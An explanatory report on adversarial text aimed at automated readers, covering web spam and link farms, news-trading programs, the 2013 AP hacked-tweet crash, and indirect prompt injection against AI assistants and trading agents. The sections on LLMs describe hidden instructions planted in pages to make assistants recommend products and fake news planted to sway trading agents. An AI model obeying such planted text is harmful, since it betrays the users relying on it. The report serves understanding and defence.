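# Adversarial content aimed at automated readers in markets and on the web

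## What is an automated reader, and how can text exploit one?

An automated reader is a program that takes in text and ranks it, trades on it, answers from it or acts on it before any person has read it. Search engines came first, followed by programs that trade shares on the news, AI assistants that look things up on the web and, most recently, AI agents that fill in forms and spend money. All of them take in text from strangers, some of whom write with the program in mind. Adversarial content is text that somebody writes or places to push an automated reader towards a result its user would not have wanted. The problem is older than chatbots. In 2000 Andrei Broder, then chief scientist at the search engine AltaVista, coined the phrase "adversarial information retrieval" for searching collections that somebody has tampered with.

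### From raw text to a decision

A search engine works in three stages, which Google calls crawling, indexing and serving. A program called a crawler follows links from known pages to new ones and downloads them. It runs each page's code in a recent version of the Chrome browser, because many pages don't load their text until their code runs. Indexing software then analyses the page's words, title and image descriptions. It also groups near-identical pages and picks one to represent each group. When someone types a query, the engine looks up matching pages and ranks them using, according to Google, hundreds of factors.

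Google takes no payment for rank, so anyone who wants a higher place has to influence the material the engine collects, much of which site owners control. A site's owner writes its words, titles and image descriptions, and decides what the server sends to a crawler (sending it something different from what people get is called cloaking). The owner can also arrange links from other sites, which Google's early PageRank formula treated as votes. But the engine only ranks pages, and a person who opens one can still see if it is rubbish.

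Trading programs can act on a news story without a person checking it first. The simplest ones match keywords in headlines. Others use news analytics, which are machine-generated scores of a story's relevance and tone that specialist firms sell to traders within moments of publication. RavenPack's *User Guide and Service Overview for WRDS Users* (2016) describes how one large provider produces them. Software identifies the companies a story mentions, then breaks up the headline and compares it with thousands of templates. For example, a company name followed by a form of the verb "file" and the word "bankruptcy" puts the story in the bankruptcy category. The software then gives each company a relevance score from 0 to 100. A company at the centre of a recognised event gets 100, while a broker that only changed its rating of another company's shares gets 20. If there is no recognised event,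 the score depends on how early and how often the company's name appears, and on how many other names are in the story. The tone score comes partly from more than 12,000 rules that classify words and phrases as positive or negative, and partly from software trained on stories labelled by financial experts. Stories reached subscribers an average of 250 milliseconds after they arrived.

What happens next depends on the subscriber's own program. RavenPack advised clients to drop anything with a relevance below 90, and von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) found in *First to "Read" the News* that share prices reacted to articles above that mark but not to those below it. Headlines alone are delivered even faster. *Data that moves the markets* (2024), a fact sheet from LSEG, which supplies Reuters news to financial firms, advertises a headline feed with a delay of under 3 milliseconds.

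An outsider can exploit an automated reader by placing text in the sources it reads. In 2016, RavenPack took in more than 100,000 press releases and regulatory disclosures a day, worded by the companies that issued them, and monitored over 19,000 websites, including blogs. It also suggested that clients consider trading only on the first report of an event. An invented story easily passes that filter because nobody else has reported the event.

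An AI assistant answers questions in prose using a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write natural language. Many assistants also use retrieval, which fetches outside documents and adds them to what the model reads. In Google's version, the model first turns the question into several related queries, which the company calls query fan-out. For example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for herbicides, chemical-free weed removal and weed prevention. The ordinary ranking system then fetches pages, the system extracts the relevant information, and the model writes an answer with links.

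Outsiders can therefore try to influence the answer at two points. First, they can try to get a page fetched, using the same methods as in ordinary search. This includes targeting queries that no person typed, though Google treats mass-producing pages for such queries as spam. Second, they can choose the page's wording, which becomes part of the model's input once the page is fetched. The user sees an answer and some links, and may never open the page.

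An AI agent is a system built on an LLM that also takes actions for a user, such as browsing, buying or trading. *Introduction to agents* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2025), a Google guide for web developers, divides an agent's work into four steps: receive the request, plan, carry out the plan, and save any lessons to memory. Each click can open another page, so outside text enters repeatedly during a single task. The agent also receives the page in a different form than a person does. *Build agent-friendly websites* (Kulikowski and More) describes three main views: a screenshot, which a vision model interprets; the page's HTML code; and the accessibility tree, a simplified list of buttons, fields and labels that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. One view may include text that another leaves out.

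An outsider can tamper with any of these views and can also attack other parts of the system. Google DeepMind researchers, as reported by the news site The Decoder, sort "AI agent traps" into six kinds by target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, interactions with other agents, or human supervisor. Klepper and Kulikowski want agents to ask for confirmation before a purchase. This involves a person in the decision, but a person who relies on the agent's account of the page has not seen the content the agent received.

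For trading agents, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, give an exact description of the reader and the attack. They write the agent as a function π:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is the day's market data and x is the text the agent reads, such as news, social media posts and analyst commentary. The output is an action α (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two prices at which to close the position automatically, one to take a profit and one to cap a loss. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or its instructions and can only post in a public channel that feeds x. A planted text a succeeds if adding it changes the decision:

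π(m, x ⊕ a) ≠ π(m, x)

The comparison covers the action and the number of shares, but not the two prices. The attack success rate is the percentage of trials in which the decision changes. Other studies define success differently, so their attack success rates are not always comparable.

### Signals, evidence and instructions

Text can exploit an automated reader by boosting a signal that the program uses as a stand-in for quality, by supplying false evidence, or by giving the program instructions.

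Ranking programs can't measure a page's quality directly, so they measure things that tend to go with it, such as matching words and links from other pages. Someone who knows this can give a poor page the same features. Google's spam policies list the standard methods, including buying links and keyword stuffing, which means repeating search terms until the text sounds unnatural. In markets, a company can similarly write a press release that puts its name in the headline and favours words that the tone rules count as positive, without saying anything untrue.

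False evidence can mislead a reader that is working as designed. Programs that trade on news are built to react to reports such as a chief executive's arrest, and neither a keyword matcher nor an LLM can tell from the words alone whether the arrest took place. One example is the false report of explosions at the White House tweeted from the Associated Press's hacked account in April 2013. Wang and Saxena call a false claim "information injection" when it contains no instruction and is planted where an AI system looks for evidence. They argue that a defence that examines only the content cannot distinguish an invented report from a genuine one of the same form. The defence would need to check the report's source or compare the report with the state of the market.

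The remaining method is to tell the reader what to do. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in outside content in the hope that an AI system reading it will obey. A keyword ranker only counts the words in such an instruction. A rule-based tone scorer checks them against its list, finds no match and rates the instruction neutral. Neither program can carry it out. Search crawlers do obey some commands, such as a site owner's request not to fetch or index a page. But those commands come from a small fixed set, which has none for a higher rank. Developers train LLMs to do what people ask in ordinary language, so anything a person could ask for is potentially a command.

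The older methods still work on LLMs. An assistant depends on rankings that people can manipulate, and in Wang and Saxena's tests, fabricated news changed far more trading decisions than planted instructions did.

### Why an LLM cannot simply ignore orders from strangers

Developers have solved a version of this problem in older software. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a command in SQL, the language of database queries, into an ordinary field on a web page, and badly written software passes it to the database to run. Developers now send the query and the typed-in values separately, so the database engine can never treat a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs may never have as complete a fix. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of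 a word, from all the tokens before it, and has no separate category for commands. David C's example is a recruiter's system that combines a request to score a CV with the CV itself. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV telling the system to approve it, the model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's instruction as one run of text.

Whenever an assistant or agent fetches a page, the application likewise joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the page into a single token sequence, which then passes through the same layers of the network, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes. Developers can help by putting markers around the page or a warning in front of it. But the model weighs them along with the rest of its input, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that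 they do not create a hard security boundary.

An LLM converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, in the same way for instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models of this design. The paper compares them to computers that keep program code and data in one shared memory, where an attacker can craft data that the machine runs as code. The theorem rules out a guarantee but not a very low failure rate, and it covers only models whose architecture does not enforce a separation between instructions and data.

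Some researchers are trying to build that separation into models. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data, so that the same word is represented by different numbers in a document and in an instruction. Even without safety training, models with this change scored better on a measure of instruction-data separation that Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues had introduced in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2024). This makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it still might.

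A planted instruction can also fail. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injected instruction and the success of the attack as separate events, because a model may process the sentence and carry on with its task. The harm from a successful attack depends on what the system has permission to do. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting security engineers' term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. A tricked assistant writes a bad answer, while an agent that holds the user's payment details could buy the wrong thing.

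### One product page, three readers

Suppose a shop sells a camping stove online. The page has a photograph, a price, an honest description and a mention of a laboratory award that the shop made up. A block of search terms sits at the foot of the page in white letters on a white background. The page's code also contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend this stove, which is invisible in a browser.

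| Part of the page | Person with a browser | Keyword ranker | LLM given extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and layout | Sees them | Not in the count | Not in the text |
| Honest description | Reads or skims it | Counts its words | Receives it |
| Invented award | Sees it, may believe it | Counts its words | Receives it as a claim about the stove |
| White-on-white search terms | Sees a blank strip | Counts every one | Receives a stretch of odd repetition |
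| Sentence for AI systems | Sees nothing | Counts its words, if it indexes that part | Receives it, if extraction keeps that part |

Suppose the ranker only counts how often the words of a query appear. For "light camping stove", the description scores 9 because it contains "stove" six times, "camping" twice and "light" once. The hidden block repeats each word 20 times, which raises the score to 69. A rival page for a better stove, which scores 14 without hidden text, drops to second place. Modern search engines are much more sophisticated, but any signal they use gives sellers a similar reason to inflate it.

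The LLM has a different difficulty, because extraction to plain text removes colour, size and position, so the description, the award, the term list and the order arrive as one string. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of the planted instructions collected were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. When 13 models summarized web pages containing such instructions, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% where the format kept the page's structure. The shop's hidden order would therefore probably fail, but the invented award could still work, because keeping the page's structure does not show that the claim is false.

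### Where optimization turns into manipulation

Much writing for machines is harmless or even useful. Kulikowski and More advise site owners to label their form fields, use proper buttons and keep the layout stable, all of which they note also helps human visitors. Generative engine optimization (GEO), the shaping of content so that AI-written answers cite or recommend it, can simply mean writing clearly and providing first-hand information. Google advises site owners to skip most of the supposed tricks, such as special files for AI systems, and ask whether visitors would find the content satisfying.

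That question is sensible for a shopkeeper, but it doesn't separate acceptable text from manipulation, because a page can satisfy every visitor and still carry a hidden instruction to AI systems. Concealment isn't a reliable test either. Google allows text that only screen readers pick up and text folded behind tabs, while the stove's invented award is in plain view. Google's definition of spam covers techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems, including AI-written responses, but it leaves open what counts as manipulation.

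A more useful test is whether the author would object if the human user saw what the machine saw and knew why it was there. An author wouldn't mind explaining a description written for blind customers. The shop would mind if customers saw the white-on-white terms or learned where the award came from, even though they can already see the award itself. Google similarly allows a site to sell links as long as it tags them as sponsored or tells the search engine not to count them.

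The test is awkward to apply in some cases. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions that site owners had planted to protect their content from AI systems or to expose bots. Many of those owners would presumably explain the instructions to anyone who asked, so they pass the test, even though the instructions may spoil an answer for someone who did nothing wrong. A company that replaces a gloomy word with a neutral one in its annual report, because software scores the tone, is harder to classify. Investors can read every word of the report, but whether the managers would mind them knowing the reason for the change probably varies by company, and outsiders can't tell from the text.

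## How did spammers learn to write for search engines?

Most adversarial text aimed at search engines is web spam, meaning pages or links created to get a higher ranking than their usefulness to people would justify. Spammers changed their methods whenever engines changed how they ranked pages. They repeated words when engines ranked pages by counting them, then made links once engines began to count those.

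### Keyword stuffing and hidden text

Early engines ranked pages mainly by matching words. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain the standard measure, TFIDF, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 survey that drew on the experience of staff at a large search company. TFIDF multiplies a word's share of the page by the word's rarity in the whole collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears on 4 of the collection's 40 pages, it scores (6/30) × (40/4) = 2. Spammers can do little about a word's rarity elsewhere, but they control its share of their own pages.

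Spammers can repeat a few words to raise a page's score for a few queries, or add thousands of unrelated words, sometimes an entire dictionary, to give it a small score for many queries. The second method works best for obscure searches, where so few pages compete that even a low-scoring page can reach the top.

Pages like this look terrible, so spammers hid the extra words from visitors by printing them in the background colour or putting them in meta tags, which are descriptions in a page's code that browsers don't display. Engines responded by giving meta tags little or no weight. They also began to filter out plain repetition, and some spammers then scattered their search terms through news articles copied from other sites.

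By 1997, search results were so poor that only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name. Google's founders, Brin and Page, reported this in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their 1998 paper describing the Google prototype. They blamed both the growth of the web and deliberate manipulation, which already supported numerous specialist companies. The share of web servers on .com domains had risen from 1.5% in 1993 to over 60% in 1997, so far more site owners had something to sell.

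### PageRank and the link farm

Brin and Page wanted a signal that a page's owner couldn't simply type in. Their PageRank score treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have high scores themselves. In the form that later papers use, the score of page p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Brin and Page explained the formula with a "random surfer" who keeps clicking links. At each step the surfer follows a link with probability d and otherwise jumps to a random page, and a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. (The 1998 paper has 1 − d as the first term, without dividing by N, which multiplies every score by N and leaves the order unchanged.)

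Votes from strangers are harder to fake than words, but a spammer can put up pages too. Suppose a spammer owns a target page and k supporting pages. Each supporting page links only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody else links to any of these pages. Let t be the target's score and b the score of each supporting page. The formula gives:

b = (1 − d)/N + dt/k

t = (1 − d)/N + dkb

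Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

t = (1 − d)/N + dk(1 − d)/N + d²t

Moving the last term to the left gives t(1 − d²) = (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N. Since 1 − d² = (1 − d)(1 + d), this simplifies to:

t = (1 + dk)/((1 + d)N)

If every page on the web has at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average is 1/N. With d = 0.85 and 100 supporting pages, the target's score is (1 + 85)/1.85 times the average, or about 46 times.

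The farm's 101 pages still have the combined score of 101 average pages, but each supporting page has only about 0.55 of an average score and the target gets the rest. The target's links back to the supporting pages matter a lot because they keep its score circulating inside the farm. If the target linked only to outside pages that never led back, its score would be about 13 times the average.

In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They also found that spammers can gain by cooperating. If two spammers each have 100 supporting pages and link their targets only to each other, the formula gives both targets 86 times the average score.

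Search engines combined PageRank with word matching and other signals, so a high PageRank didn't guarantee a high position. But the target page's PageRank grows in proportion to the number of supporting pages, so the main limit on a farm was the cost of those pages. Large farms were too expensive until domain names and hosting became cheap, and by 2005 they were very common.

The most efficient link farm is also the easiest to recognise, because software builds thousands of pages with exactly the same number of links, which rarely happens naturally. Another detection method estimates how much of a page's PageRank would remain if the random surfer could jump only to known good pages. In a test on 31 million sites, it flagged about 25,000, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that roughly 95% of those were the targets of very large farms. Spammers could make their farms less regular to escape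 detection, but this lowered the target's score.

### Comment spam, doorway pages and cloaking

A link from an established site was worth more than a link from a new page in a link farm, so spammers also put links on other people's sites. They posted them in comments on blogs, message boards and guest books, and slipped them into web directories. Some started spam blogs, which existed mainly to carry links and often consisted of copied text. Others published something useful, such as copies of software manuals, and hid links to their spam on the same pages. People who linked to the manuals unknowingly raised the spam's score.

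Comment spam was a nuisance to both bloggers and search engines, and some bloggers shared lists of the domains that spammers advertised. Tagging the links so that search engines don't count them keeps the spam from affecting rankings, though the comments may still bring a few readers to the advertised sites.

Spammers also needed to hide what they had done from visitors and search company staff. One method was the doorway page, which is written to rank well and sends visitors straight to a different page. Unlike Google's crawler today, crawlers in 2005 didn't run a page's scripts, so they indexed the doorway page and missed the redirect.

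Cloaking achieved something similar on the server, by sending crawlers a different page from the one people saw. Servers could recognise crawlers by their network addresses or by the names they gave when requesting a page. Search engines could respond by having their crawlers pose as ordinary browsers, but they couldn't treat every difference as abuse, because a few sites sent crawlers a version without menus and advertisements, which made the page easier to index.

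### TrustRank

Link farms exploit the random jump in PageRank, which gives every page a small score whatever links to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed letting the surfer jump only to a short list of sites that a person had checked. With S approved sites, the first term of the formula becomes (1 − d)/S for each of them and zero for every other site. Trust then flows along links from the approved sites and gets weaker with each step. A farm that no outside site links to scores zero, however many pages it has.

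The method relies on good sites seldom linking to spam. Spam often links to good sites, but it gains no trust by doing so, because a link passes trust only to the page it points to. Brin and Page had already suggested in 1998 that restricting the random jump to certain pages could make PageRank very hard to manipulate.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista index of August 2003. To find good starting points, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites from which a surfer can reach many others. The top of the resulting ranking was full of spam, because spammers had copied entire web directories. The researchers therefore kept only sites listed in a major directory, which cut the candidates from 25,000 to about 7,900. They inspected 1,250 of these and approved 178.

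"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tested its method by sorting all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, and sampling 50 sites from each. Of the 748 sampled sites that could be classified, 135 were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest PageRank group and about 50% in the ninth and tenth. Ranking the sites by TrustRank instead left virtually no spam in the top five groups.

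A weakness of the test is that one researcher did all the classifying, after watching how a search company's experts worked. TrustRank also couldn't distinguish among the more than 13 million sites that had no incoming links, although these ranked low anyway. It also passes trust through any link from a good site, including one that a spammer left in a comment.

### Content farms, Panda and Penguin

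A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people search for. Its pages can have readable text, no hidden words and ordinary links, so checking for technical tricks won't catch them, and the search engine has to assess the quality of the site.

Google's attempt to do this, which became known as Panda, launched in the United States in February 2011 and demoted sites that copied others or offered little of use. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that results changed noticeably for 11.8% of queries. Google also compared the change with data from a browser extension that let people block sites, and found that Panda had demoted 84% of the several dozen domains users blocked most. Google hadn't used that data to design Panda, so this is decent evidence that it demoted sites people disliked, though it doesn't show how many good sites it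 also demoted.

That risk was real because the content farms varied in quality. eWeek's *Google Panda Search Upgrade Goes International* described the main target as sites like Demand Media's eHow, which published both solid and poor articles.

When Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide that April, it also began to use the blocking data in some cases, so the data could no longer serve as an independent check. The new signals affected about 2% of US queries. According to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011), the August rollout typically changed 6% to 9% of queries in each language.

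The April 2012 change that became known as Penguin targeted older methods. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) named keyword stuffing and link schemes, and gave as one example a page of garbled text with links unrelated to its subject. Google expected users to notice a difference in about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of queries in Polish, which had more spam. It kept the signals secret so that spammers couldn't work around them.

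All these percentages measure how many result pages changed. They don't measure how much spam there was before or after, or whether searchers were better off.

### Mass-produced text and the 2024 policies

LLMs reduced the cost of readable text to almost nothing. On a budget of $300, He and Govindan used LLMs to rewrite the main text of 1,172 websites, at about 15 pages each. That is about 26 cents a site, not counting domain names or hosting.

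Google had a rule against using automation to manipulate rankings, but it was becoming difficult to tell whether a program had written a page. In March 2024 the company replaced the rule with a policy on "scaled content abuse", which prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users, whether people, programs or both do the work (Google, 2024). Publishing AI-written text therefore does not break the policy by itself.

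Two more policies dealt with spam that exploits a site's existing reputation. One covers expired domains, such as a former medical site that a new owner fills with casino pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had listed this trick in their survey 19 years earlier. The other covers "site reputation abuse", where an outside company publishes poor material on a respected site to benefit from its standing, such as payday loan reviews on an educational website.

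Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) predicted a 40% reduction in low-quality, unoriginal content in search results, and an update in April raised the figure to 45%. Google didn't explain how it measured this. The prediction included the effect of work that began in 2022, so the reduction can't be attributed to the new policies alone. In 2026 Google extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers.

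### How much spam reaches the results?

Early studies mostly counted spam on the web as a whole. In manual checks of crawls from 2002 and 2003, 6.9% and 8.1% of sampled pages were spam. The share that searchers see may be higher or lower, depending on how well an engine filters its results.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones", for products ranging from the popular to the obscure. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that searches an archive of 200 million popular pages.

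The team counted affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. These links aren't spam in themselves, but they give a site a reason to chase clicks. The researchers also classified the most frequent sites by hand, separating outright spam from "review farms", which publish low-effort product lists alongside some superficial articles.

| | Google, through Startpage | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
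|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Most frequent sites classed as spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Most frequent sites classed as review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole archive had affiliate links. Product reviews naturally have more of them than other pages, which explains part of the gap. ChatNoir's figures may be lower because its collection is smaller, or because spammers have little reason to write for a research engine.

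Pages that ranked higher had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording on average. The correlation between position and affiliate links was almost perfect, at −0.99, but it compares averages for each position across a huge number of pages, so it can't predict where a particular page will rank.

After two Google updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared from its results. Pages with many affiliate links gradually returned between updates, but Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing had started with worse results and improved more. Its 95th percentile for affiliate links per page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Over the same year, the wording of results became more repetitive on all the engines.

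The study can't settle the question in its title. One year is too short to establish a long-term decline, and product reviews attract more commercial spam than most subjects. Bevendorff and colleagues didn't ask searchers whether the results were useful. They also couldn't be sure that an update had caused a site to vanish from the results, particularly on Bing, which publishes less about its changes. Sites were also hard to classify, and the two people doing it disagreed in seven cases about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm.

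More recently, He and Govindan (2026) measured how often machine-written sites appear in search results. In *DeGenTWeb*, they searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions between February and August 2025 and tested 15 pages from each site with enough suitable text. They classified 13.6% of the sites as mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the queries had at least one such site in the top 20 results. Judging whole sites instead of single pages kept the false positive rate to 0.12% in tests on sites from 2014, before LLMs were in wide use. The true share is probably higher than 13.6%, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

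In Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, the share of mostly machine-written sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counted pages instead of sites, included text that people had written and AI had edited, and put the share at about 24% in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked domains and 11.6% on the most central ones, as measured by PageRank. A search engine that favours well-linked sites should therefore show people less AI text than a random sample of the web would. AI assistants still cite some of it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the cited pages it could check appeared to be AI-generated.

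None of these studies measures spam directly. A small business may use AI to write a useful page about its services. But He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites were more likely than others to sell something and less likely to encourage repeat visits, for example through subscriptions. That fits a business model based on search traffic, but it doesn't prove that the pages are bad.

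Bevendorff's study may now be harder to repeat. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google has been sending altered results since September 2026 to suspected rank trackers, programs that record where sites appear in search results. One tracker found altered results on 8.0% of its pages, and the search analytics company Ahrefs estimated between 5% and 20%, depending on the provider. If the reports are right, Google is using a form of cloaking itself, and researchers who collect results automatically need to check that they match what people see.

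### Did the penalties work?

Penalties haven't ended web spam. Google was still targeting keyword stuffing in 2012, well over a decade after search engines began countering it, and it released two more spam updates in August and September 2026.

Search engines have made some kinds of spam less profitable. Many of the spam sites that Bevendorff and colleagues identified were defunct by the end of the study, so their owners had to keep starting again. Link farms lose some of their power when they disguise their structure, and an isolated farm gets nothing from a system like TrustRank. It's hard to say how much this costs spammers overall, because none of the studies looked at their finances.

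The clearest effect has been to push spam onto sites that already have a good reputation. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion*, found that advertisements for illicit goods and services had reached all four search engines they studied by exploiting tens of thousands of high-ranking websites. The spammers didn't have to keep breaking into those sites, so the method took less effort and was hard to spot. Other spammers buy expired domains or pay for space on a respected site.

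Penalizing this kind of spam can also hurt the site that hosts it. Google's policy on site reputation has led to an investigation by the European Commission. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation misguided, and the company points out that a German court dismissed a similar complaint. AI text probably makes an established site's reputation even more valuable to spammers, since almost anyone can now fill a site with readable pages, but a new site has few links from others.

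## Did news-reading programs cause the 2013 hacked-tweet crash?

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Most accounts agree that computers sped up the fall, but nobody has shown that a program reading the tweet started it. The episode still became a standard example of computers misreading the news.

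### What happened on 23 April 2013

The AP's Twitter account had about two million followers. The hackers got into it through phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving away access, according to The Hill's *Markets watchdog*. Just before the tweet, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, was at roughly 1,578, up about 1% on the day, as Wang, Kisling and Lam reported in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (2013). The false report went out at 1:07:50 p.m. in New York, and Twitter users shared it 4,000 times in under five minutes.

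Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013) put the index's fall at 14.6 points, or 0.93%, in three minutes. The companies in it were worth about $14.6 trillion, so the drop took $136.5 billion off their value. That figure includes the fall in price of every share, even the great majority that nobody sold, so it doesn't measure what traders lost. Reports of the fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies, range from 140 to 145 points. Government bonds, which frightened investors tend to buy, briefly jumped.

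The AP called the tweet bogus, the White House said Obama was fine, and prices rebounded. A week later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, discussed the crash with exchange and trading executives. In the transcript of the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2013), Bryan Durkin of the exchange company CME says that S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index, fell from 1,573 to 1,557 and returned to 1,573 within five minutes.

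### The keyword program

Almost two weeks after the crash, Rogow (2013) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that the selling began with a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". In this account, faster firms, whose programs follow price movements, then sold because prices were falling.

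In this account, the original seller could have been quite small. One programmer told Rogow that any computer science graduate could have written the program in less than a day. A software executive said that testing a new trading idea now cost $10,000, down from $1 million.

Tools for trading on tweets existed before the crash. Streambase, which supplied technology to high-speed traders, had let clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009. Other companies scanned Twitter and sent alerts to investors, and Carrier Management (2013) described them as a small but growing industry whose clients often cared most about speed. An AP article in the Press Herald said the tweet seemed designed for computers to pick up. In the same article, Ron Brown, who ran a Thomson Reuters unit selling machine-readable news, said that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered selling.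 But news agencies also use short sentences that name a place, an event and a victim when they write breaking news for people.

Rogow presented the keyword program as a known fact, but the people he quoted only explained how easily somebody could have built one. His best evidence is that some traders' systems read the tweet and did not sell. They checked it against other news sources, the locations of related tweets and the wider market, and when nothing confirmed the report, automatic kill switches stopped them from trading on it. Since these programs were reading the AP's account that afternoon, a cruder one plausibly was too.

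Later writers have often left out this uncertainty. For example, *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), a computer science paper, states that trading bots used the tweet as a signal within seconds.

### Did people sell first?

Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex analyses market data, thought that people made the first trades. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports his finding that high-speed trading firms first reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs respond to new data within milliseconds, and most of those that trade on news respond only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. Fifteen seconds is very slow for such a program, but long enough for a person to read a tweet and place an order.

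Keith Fishe and Larry Tabb made similar points at the CFTC meeting. Fishe found it hard to believe that a program had picked up the tweet and traded on it, given the lag between the tweet and the trade that moved the market. He also doubted that anyone would risk their bank on software that a misplaced comma could confuse. Tabb said that few firms yet traded on Twitter, because it was hard for a program to tell who was writing and whether they knew anything. He said that paid news feeds from companies like Dow Jones were more secure and came with years of past data for testing, and he was sure that the same report on one of those feeds would have caused a much more severe reaction.

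The timing is the strongest evidence against the keyword program, but it isn't conclusive. A small firm's homemade program might check Twitter only every few seconds, or wait until enough people have shared a tweet. Fishe's argument about prudence applies only to prudent firms, and Rogow suspected a firm that had skipped the usual checks.

People also had reasons to sell. Two bombs had killed people at the Boston Marathon the week before, and investors were on edge. Cliff Lewis asked the CFTC meeting how far prices should have fallen if the White House report had been true. Nobody answered, but a 1% drop does not seem excessive for an attack that injured the president. Such rumours also predate Twitter. Michael Gorham, who had spent 18 years at CME, recalled that false reports of the president's assassination used to go round a couple of times a year.

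### Traders who cancelled their orders

Prices can fall sharply without much selling. A share's price depends on the buy orders waiting in the market, many of them from high-speed firms that can cancel instantly. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 1,000 shares at $100.00, another 1,000 at $99.99, and so on down in one-cent steps. A sale of 3,000 shares lowers the price by two cents. If buyers cancel half of the orders at each price, the same sale lowers the price by five cents.

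Several traders thought this had happened. One told Business Standard that high-frequency traders cancel their orders "on even one little tweet" and, unlike the market makers of the past, have no obligation to stay. Hunsader said 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. According to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013), bond futures traders saw the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widen sharply.

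At the CFTC meeting, Durkin described much calmer trading. He said CME's market had plenty of orders throughout and moved quickly but step by step, never sharply enough to set off its automatic safeguards. Both descriptions could be right, because they cover different markets. Neither man was neutral, since CME wanted to show that its exchange had coped and Hunsader was a harsh critic of high-speed trading.

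Some programs may have cancelled orders because they read the tweet, and others because buying had slowed or prices had dropped. The AP's article reported a theory that traders paused to read the news and programs treated the pause as a sign of falling demand. Hunsader combined the explanations, suggesting that programs might have processed the bad news without trading on it, which made them quicker to leave the market once people started to sell. If he was right, machine reading worsened the crash but didn't start it.

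### Why the question is still open

Several US agencies looked into the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, said it wanted to understand such large swings, and the CFTC examined five minutes of trading in 28 futures contracts. By 6 May neither had identified a firm that set off the selling. The CFTC lacked basic information at the time. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, told the April meeting that the commissioners had yet to approve a rule to reveal who actually owned and controlled futures accounts.

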